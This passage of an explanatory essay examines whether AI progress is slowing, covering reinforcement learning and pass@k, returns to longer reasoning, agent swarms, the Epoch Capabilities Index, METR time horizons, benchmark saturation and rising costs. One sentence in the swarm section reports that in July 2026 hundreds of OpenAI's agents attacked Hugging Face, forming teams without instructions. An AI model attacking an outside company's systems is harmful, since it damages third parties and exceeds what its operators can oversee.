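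Yue and colleagues conclude that RL helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger model, did extend the range of problems models could solve. If the finding about RL held generally, pre-training would set a limit that RL alone could not raise, and diminishing returns in pre-training would matter much more.

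One reply is that the RL runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe a study, ProRL, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can either raise or lower a model's success rate when it is allowed many attempts at a problem. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the model did better with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change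 on one programming benchmark.

They also sorted the model's solutions by method. RL reduced the average number of distinct methods per problem from 3.24 to 2.66, an example of the loss of variety discussed later. But 12.7 percent of the RL-trained model's responses used a method that the base model never used in its 16 attempts at the same problem. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL-trained model's used a faster search.

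This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because a method that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that pass@k can rise or fall even if training only changes how often the model uses its existing methods. The change depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. RL can make a rare but useful method common enough to appear in the sample, or so rare that it disappears. So neither the BoxNet result nor a lower pass@1,024 proves that RL created or destroyed an ability.

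*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts for three families of models. The method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what it has learned. Since the teacher supplies the new patterns of reasoning, this is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. It shows that developers can get around the limit if they have a suitable teacher, though a developer whose model is already the best in the world may not have one.

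Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the practical effect can be enormous. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The first model could in principle solve the task, but nobody would ever see it do so. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The limit they describe matters most when a task needs a step that the base model would practically never take.

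### What longer reasoning buys

Developers usually plot accuracy against inference compute on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. The points often lie close to a straight line. One explanation is that problems differ greatly in how much reasoning they need. Suppose a quarter of the problems in a test need 1,000 tokens, another quarter 10,000, another 100,000 and the rest a million. Each tenfold increase in tokens then raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the straight part is the middle of an S-curve.

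Ord considers a rise in score from 20 to 80 percent for 100 times the inference compute fairly typical, though some tests show worse returns. The table shows how many tokens per problem a model would need at that rate if it starts with 1,000.

| Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 125,000 |

The first 30 points of improvement took 9,000 extra tokens per problem, and the next 30 took 90,000. Someone has to pay for these tokens on every problem, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all later use. Ord argues that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. But developers can train a new model on another model's long solutions (distillation), which makes this distinction less sharp.

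Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied how the size of a reasoning model affects the length of problem it can handle. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem length, as it would if each extra item carried the same small risk of a mistake.

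In addition, the typical length a model could handle grew from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. If mistakes are independent, the error rate per number fell from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the length by about 1.61, so doubling the length takes about 2.7 times as many parameters. But larger models used about as many tokens as smaller ones to reach a correct answer.

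Laber and colleagues see these results as a possible limit on simply making models bigger. The returns diminish, but much less steeply than in pre-training. Doubling the manageable length would take about seven times the compute if the developer enlarged the training text in proportion to the model, while halving the reducible loss in pre-training takes about 49 times. The study's main weakness is its narrow range of models and tasks. All five models came from one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, and an agent that can run code would add up 364 numbers with a short program.

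Longer tasks give a better idea of how agents work in practice. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed how ten models performed on 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks, such as speeding up software or developing other AI models. They recorded each model's best verified solution at regular intervals, for up to 12 hours on one of the benchmarks. The average score rose from 38.3 out of 100 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the last. Over the same intervals, the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83 to 48 percent.

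The average kept rising while a growing share of the compute went to runs that had stalled. Zheng and colleagues devised a rule that stops a run when the expected gain no longer justifies continuing. Applied to the recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and reduced the final score by 2.4 percent on one benchmark and 3.3 percent on the other. Part of the apparent decline in returns therefore came from waste that better management could avoid.

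In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores early on, but their scores diverged as they worked longer. A short test may therefore be a poor guide to which model would gain most from more time. The runs cover only a five- or sixfold range of working time, which is too narrow to predict what agents would achieve if they worked for weeks.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

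Instead of reasoning for longer, a model can make many separate attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of failure is 1 – p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 – p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 – (1 – p)^k

With p = 0.01, the first 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of success, and the next 200 raise it only to 95 percent. The table applies the formula to problems at four levels of difficulty, and the last column gives the average for a test with equal numbers of each.

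| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

On this imaginary test, the score rises by a little over 20 points when attempts increase from 10 to 100, and again from 100 to 1,000. It levels off at 75 percent because no number of attempts solves a problem with p = 0, though someone who saw only the results up to 1,000 attempts might expect it to keep rising to 100 percent.

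Real attempts are not fully independent, since they come from the same model. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts on average, but misunderstands half of the problems in the same way every time. It then never solves those problems and has a 2 percent chance per attempt on the rest. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it solves 43 percent of the problems, instead of the 63 percent it would solve if every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance. Even with a million attempts, it solves no more than half. Anything that makes a model's answers more alike reduces the value of repeated attempts.

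The formula also applies only if someone can recognise the right answer. With a proof checker or a good set of tests, one success in 300 attempts is enough. Without them, people often take the most frequent answer, which would probably miss a correct answer that came up only three times in 300. Repeated attempts therefore help much more on tasks with checkable answers than on questions of judgement.

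### Can a swarm solve harder problems?

Agents can also divide up work, exchange results and correct one another. In October 2026 Naam argued that large groups of agents, often called swarms, add speed more than problem-solving power. A thousand agents can work through a thousand separate tasks about a thousand times as fast as one. But Naam says that on a single hard problem, the benefit of adding agents often shrinks very quickly and may disappear.

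Naam mainly criticizes assumptions used in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. In a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many AI researchers produce twice as many papers, although improvements also become harder to find. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam compares such assumptions with experiments on groups of up to 100 agents. The measured gains on harder problems are far smaller than assumed, and in the clearest results for larger teams, gains appear to grow logarithmically with team size, or more slowly.

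The difference grows with the number of agents. Suppose two agents produce twice as much as one. If output is proportional to the number of agents, 100 agents produce 100 times as much as one, and a billion produce a billion times as much. If each doubling adds only as much as the first, 100 agents produce 7.6 times as much, and a billion produce about 31 times as much. Naam's own extrapolation to a billion agents also puts the measured curves orders of magnitude below the assumed ones. He acknowledges that the experiments are imperfect and that he would like more data. Going from 100 agents to a billion is also a very long extrapolation.

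Another experiment suggests that adding agents can make results worse. According to *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard had agents identify a national flag when each could see only part of it. The agents shared their guesses until at least 85 percent agreed for three rounds in a row. Groups of about 16 did best. Smaller groups could not gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps. But the game requires agreement, whereas a group of agents looking for a proof needs only one of them to find it and a reliable way to check it.

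These results may, however, reflect how developers used to organise agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many groups of agents relied on elaborate written instructions, and predicted that this would not last. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and rewards for reaching goals together. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, said the behaviour was very difficult to train. In July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they formed teams and divided up the work without instructions.

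One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* reports that its author, who teaches managers, had expected people would need to carefully design how groups of AI agents are organised, but now thinks AI can learn to do this too. This is one observer's impression, but experiments with agents that were not trained to cooperate may be a poor guide to how agents with that training would perform.

Swarms may also get around the limit on how much text a single model can take in at once. Understanding AI suggests that splitting a task among many agents could be an elegant solution. The article also warns of groupthink, which would make the agents' mistakes more alike, and expects swarms to help only "up to a point".

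The benefit of using many agents depends heavily on whether a problem divides into parts that they can check separately. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and an agent has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right. An attempt at the whole problem has a one in ten billion chance of success, so 500 separate attempts are almost certain to fail. If the agents can verify each step and share it before moving on, 50 attempts per step, or 500 single-step attempts in total, give a 95 percent chance of completing all ten. Mathematics with formal proofs often divides up like this. AI research may be harder to divide this way, since an idea that looks good in a small experiment can fail in a large one.

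Speed and problem-solving power are also hard to separate. In the run behind OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, around 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. In practice, only a large group of agents can solve a problem that would take one agent that long. But a thousand agents might have done nearly as well, since, as Naam points out, the number of agents does not show how much each additional one contributed.

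Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* supports his broader point by arguing that forecasts need to account for both how quickly technology supplies more research effort and how quickly it improves our ability to use a lot of that effort at once. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably later than simple models imply. On this view, training agents to cooperate is one way to improve the returns to adding more of them.

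Noah Smith doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models keep improving, and the formula for repeated attempts supports him. If a better model raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 0.001 to 0.01, 100 attempts achieve what used to take about 1,000. If it raises p from zero to any positive number, enough attempts can solve a problem that no number of attempts by copies of the old model could have solved.

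## Has measured progress slowed?

To tell whether AI is improving more slowly each year, researchers need a measure that keeps working as models get better. A single benchmark stops working once models can answer most of its questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly depends only on its ability and the question's difficulty, through the logistic function, a common formula for an S-curve:

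chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty – ability))

The table applies this to two imaginary tests. Every question on test A has a difficulty of 0, and every question on test B has a difficulty of 4. Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next.

| Ability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| –4 | 2% | 0.03% |
| –2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
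| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% |

Anyone who followed only test A would conclude that progress took off and then stalled, although ability rose at a constant pace throughout. Researchers call the apparent stall saturation, which means that models score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. On test B, by contrast, ability seems not to improve in the first few rows.

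MMLU, the set of exam questions that showed Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, went through this whole cycle. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, a gain of less than 4 points in two years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) points out that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93 percent without cheating. AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

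Points on different tests are not comparable either. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives the best scores at the beginning of 2025 and later that year. They rose from about 5 to 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from over 100 fields, and from about 75 to 85 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. By the formula above, the first gain is worth about 1.8 units of ability and the second about 0.6, although the same industry made both in roughly the same period. This conversion assumes that scores on the two tests rise equally steeply with ability, which nobody can check by looking at each test separately.

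### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits S-curves to all the results at once to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. This works because the benchmarks overlap. In the table, a model scores 98 percent on test A and 50 percent on test B, so B is 4 units harder. A later model that scores 98 percent on B must then have an ability of 8, even though the two models score almost the same on A.

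Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counted 37 benchmarks in the index in spring 2026. Epoch sets the scale by scoring the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has published the following scores for four models that led the field:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
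| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The pace between neighbouring rows goes from a little under 10 points a year to about 16, but a rate based on two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. Epoch's own estimates use many more models. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers data to December 2025, found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI tracks its own version of the index and puts growth at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

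On this measure, yearly progress sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since. The November 2024 press reports about Orion and the plateau in pre-training appeared several months after progress sped up, while developers were turning to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

The index has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call a model with 167 points 11 percent better than one with 150. Differences between scores are more meaningful, because on any one benchmark the same gain in points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every 4.3 months. Steady progress on the ECI can therefore be exponential progress in task length, and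 neither measure is the correct one. The index also omits the cost of these gains, which has risen steeply.

Its other weakness is that it can only summarise the benchmarks that go into it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores.

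### How long a hard test lasts

Some of the hardest tests have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved in little more than a year. Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent. In June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after dealing with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set in September and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

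The two percentages come from different sets of problems, so the rise between them is approximate, but correcting errors in the problems cannot account for most of it. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable as written, a model that could solve all the others would have scored 58 percent in 2025.

ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for models for an even shorter time. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and manages what it can remember. On the same day it scored 99.9 percent on a second harness that uses memory features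 designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score for comparisons with other models. The 37-point difference between the two scores shows how much the harness can matter, and it should not be counted as progress over time.

A test's short lifetime does not prove that progress is accelerating. When the questions on a test are all about equally hard, a moderate rise in ability takes the score from near zero to near the maximum, as it does between abilities of 2 and 8 on test B. If designers aim just beyond the reach of current models, scores will start near zero and then rise quickly, even if ability grows at a constant rate.

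### Measuring models in human working time

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and pay people to complete them. They have each model attempt the same tasks and fit a logistic curve to its success rate, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent.

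The tasks have to vary widely in how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR originally combined three sets of tasks. The easiest had 66 small steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in 8 hours. This range lets METR compare GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, with GPT-5, at about three hours. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

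In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used more tasks and new testing software, and put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6 times a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17 times a year if it doubles every 89 days. The old set of tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

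The estimates become unreliable near the top of the range. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, including many that the model fails. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against relying on values above 16 hours measured with these tasks.

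For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That range covers nearly four doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the 89-day rate, which is too wide to tell whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the model's estimated horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20 percent, about a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

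Longer tasks would help, but people have to complete them to establish how long they take. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and fifty such tasks would cost at least $400,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of work to take part.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length still doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

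The same update reported much weaker results on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

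### How good are the human timings?

The scale depends on how long people took to complete the tasks, and METR has few timings for many of them. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) objects that these people were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' own peers. METR also treated the average time of successful attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this could matter by adding the uncertainty from small samples, failed attempts and tasks whose length METR had only estimated.

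Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only a percentage error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to better programmers, though the available data could not test this. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and recent progress would have been faster than METR's chart suggests.

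In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus makes the more basic objection that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. One of METR's tasks, writing software to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A person might need that long because there are many rules to type out, which could be easy for a model, or because one rule is very hard to get right, which could be impossible for it. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 24-hour horizon can do any 24-hour job. The trend itself, though, only requires that longer tasks in the set tend to be harder for models.

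### How small gains produce long tasks

Much of the argument about diminishing returns looks different when a task has many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the reason from a simple model. As in the earlier example of a 50-step task, every step must be right. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives:

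length at 50% success = ln 0.5/ln p

For other success rates, the chosen rate replaces 0.5.

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task it can complete, though the gain would look trivial on a test of single steps and many people would read it as a sign of saturation. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies that length by ten. When mistakes are rare, the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If research kept halving the error rate at regular intervals, single-step scores would flatten while the time horizon grew exponentially.

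Real tasks differ from this model. Models often correct their own mistakes. If a model makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective reliability per step is 99.9 percent, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models were more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors, and that models trained to reason at length largely avoided this.

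METR's results also suggest that the simple model is incomplete. If steps were independent and equally reliable, the 50 percent length would always be about 3.1 times the 80 percent length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about 10.7. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks because of one step it cannot do and finishes some long ones because it finds each step easy. Better reliability on familiar steps would not help with those short tasks.

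Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. As Todd describes their reasoning, a model that has learned to plan and correct itself well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A reader replied that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks cannot necessarily direct a large project for years. The forecasters' reasoning holds only if long projects consist of more of the same steps. Large projects also require decisions about what to build, and models were weak at that kind of judgement in METR's November tests.

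### Does a 50 percent success rate count?

A comment on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says that companies need AI to be 95 to 99.9 percent reliable, depending on the field, before they can use it commercially without supervision. It also says that a 50 percent success rate is very valuable to someone who reviews every result and keeps only the good ones. That is true as long as checking takes much less effort than doing the work.

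Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon drastically. Extending the logistic curve through the two figures for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90 percent success and 2 minutes at 95 percent. However, Witkin acknowledges that METR's 80 percent horizons have improved at a similar rate to its 50 percent horizons. If the trends remain parallel and horizons double every four months, models will reach a given horizon at a stricter standard a fixed time after they reach it at 50 percent. Based on Opus 4.5, that delay would be about 14 months at 80 percent and almost two and a half years at 95 percent.

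Over shorter periods, one standard can show clear progress while the other shows almost none. METR first estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Opus 4.5, released three months later, more than doubled the 50 percent horizon but added only two minutes to the 80 percent horizon. Someone who looked only at the 80 percent horizon could have reported a plateau that autumn. That horizon then rose to about an hour with Opus 4.6, according to Todd, and to about 4 hours with Mythos, according to Naam.

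### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks attract attention and can train for them. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes noticeably increased a model's measured time horizon. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which companies were already training their models to do. A company that wanted a better result could buy more practice problems of the same kind. *AI in 2025* similarly describes that year's apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real improvement, test questions leaking into training data, and tuning to a narrow set of examples.

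Marcus credits METR with leaving most of its problems unpublished, which helps against leaks but does not stop developers from training models on similar ones. That training makes models better at this kind of work, so the scores reflect real gains, but they overstate progress on everything else. Hong's results at Epoch fit this description, as do company records in which models reliably complete only those real research tasks that take minutes.

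Faulty questions usually make progress look slower, because they lower the highest score a model can reach and create a false plateau. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed, which were 27.6 percent of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model could score far above 84 percent only by luck or by already knowing what the tests expected. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A plateau at 80 percent or a rise to 95 percent would therefore have been weak evidence of whether models were still improving.

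### Was the jump in 2026 a one-off?

Mythos appeared in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and improved on it by about six months' usual progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index. But outside estimates on Epoch's scale put Mythos roughly on the existing trend. Todd offered four possible explanations for the larger internal gain. Anthropic might have been lucky or catching up with competitors. It might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, bringing forward gains that would have come later. Models might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two more plausible and suggested watching whether the next models also beat the trend.

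The pace of measured progress has mostly not changed, judging by Epoch's September estimate of 14 points a year, which is almost the same as its estimate before Mythos. The public record is compatible with a single step up by one company that had been behind. Unreleased models complicate this conclusion. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that, when those models are included, Anthropic's internal index has grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. If this reflects a one-off jump, the estimated speedup should shrink as newer models arrive.

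### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who extended the long-run trend have mostly predicted too little. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be no more than about 40. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend would have given slightly less than 20. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the upper end of her range, although METR measured it with a different set of tasks. Using a doubling time of six or seven months, Lee had expected models to reach a working week in 2027.

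Experts asked about AI more broadly have made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (RL) took up a sizable share of compute. Ord makes a similar argument about the end of cheap increases in RL. The November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling is still about tenfold a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

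The best-known forecast of rapid acceleration was too high. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, projected that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by that summer. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score was about 75 percent. However, 85 percent was also slightly more than a model could have scored honestly, given the benchmark's faulty tests.

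Another commenter there pointed out that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. Mythos reached about 4 hours the following spring, so the curve was only a few months early. The gap has since widened again. On the scenario's fast path, models would complete tasks that take people months by late 2026, but in METR's November update the best models manage tasks that take about a week.

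## What each further gain costs

The ECI has risen by a steady 14 points a year while the inputs behind it have multiplied. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Leading companies no longer disclose training compute for their newest models, so the latest evidence is mostly about chips and data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown by a factor of roughly 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year.

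The two sources may count capacity differently, so the lower figure is weak evidence of a slowdown. But if the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of the stock nearly doubles every year, which can continue only while that share is small.

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch estimated its power at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chip deliveries were still rising quickly that autumn. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, grew by about 65 percent from the second quarter to the third, to roughly 800,000. Their combined compute grew faster, doubling over the same period, because the newer chips are more powerful.

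Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. *America's $1T AI Gamble*, on the economics site Apricitas, puts total American spending on software, computers and data centres at over $1 trillion a year, though that includes ordinary business software.

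The revenue figures are less certain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is less than a fifth of what the four larger companies planned to invest. Those four can also draw on profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing.

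The economist Robin Hanson claims in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that AI companies' revenue has plateaued far below the level that would justify their spending. He gives no figures, and the press reports up to September show revenue growing rapidly. However, revenue is still lower than spending.

### Two prices that move in opposite directions

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used current and past prices for running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines came from the last year of Epoch's data, so they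 may not have lasted.

If prices fall tenfold each year, work that costs $100 today will cost $1 in two years. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and competition between sellers all push prices down. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms by looking only at open models, which many companies can host at competitive prices, and then removing the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold a year.

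The cost of reaching the frontier, by contrast, has risen. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Running a frontier model can also become more expensive even as the price per token falls. In the earlier example of longer reasoning, the more accurate setting took 25 times as many tokens per correct answer. If the price per token fell tenfold, each correct answer would still cost 2.5 times as much.

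A buyer mostly cares about the price of a completed task, which includes failed attempts and the work of checking them:

cost per completed task = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt)/success rate

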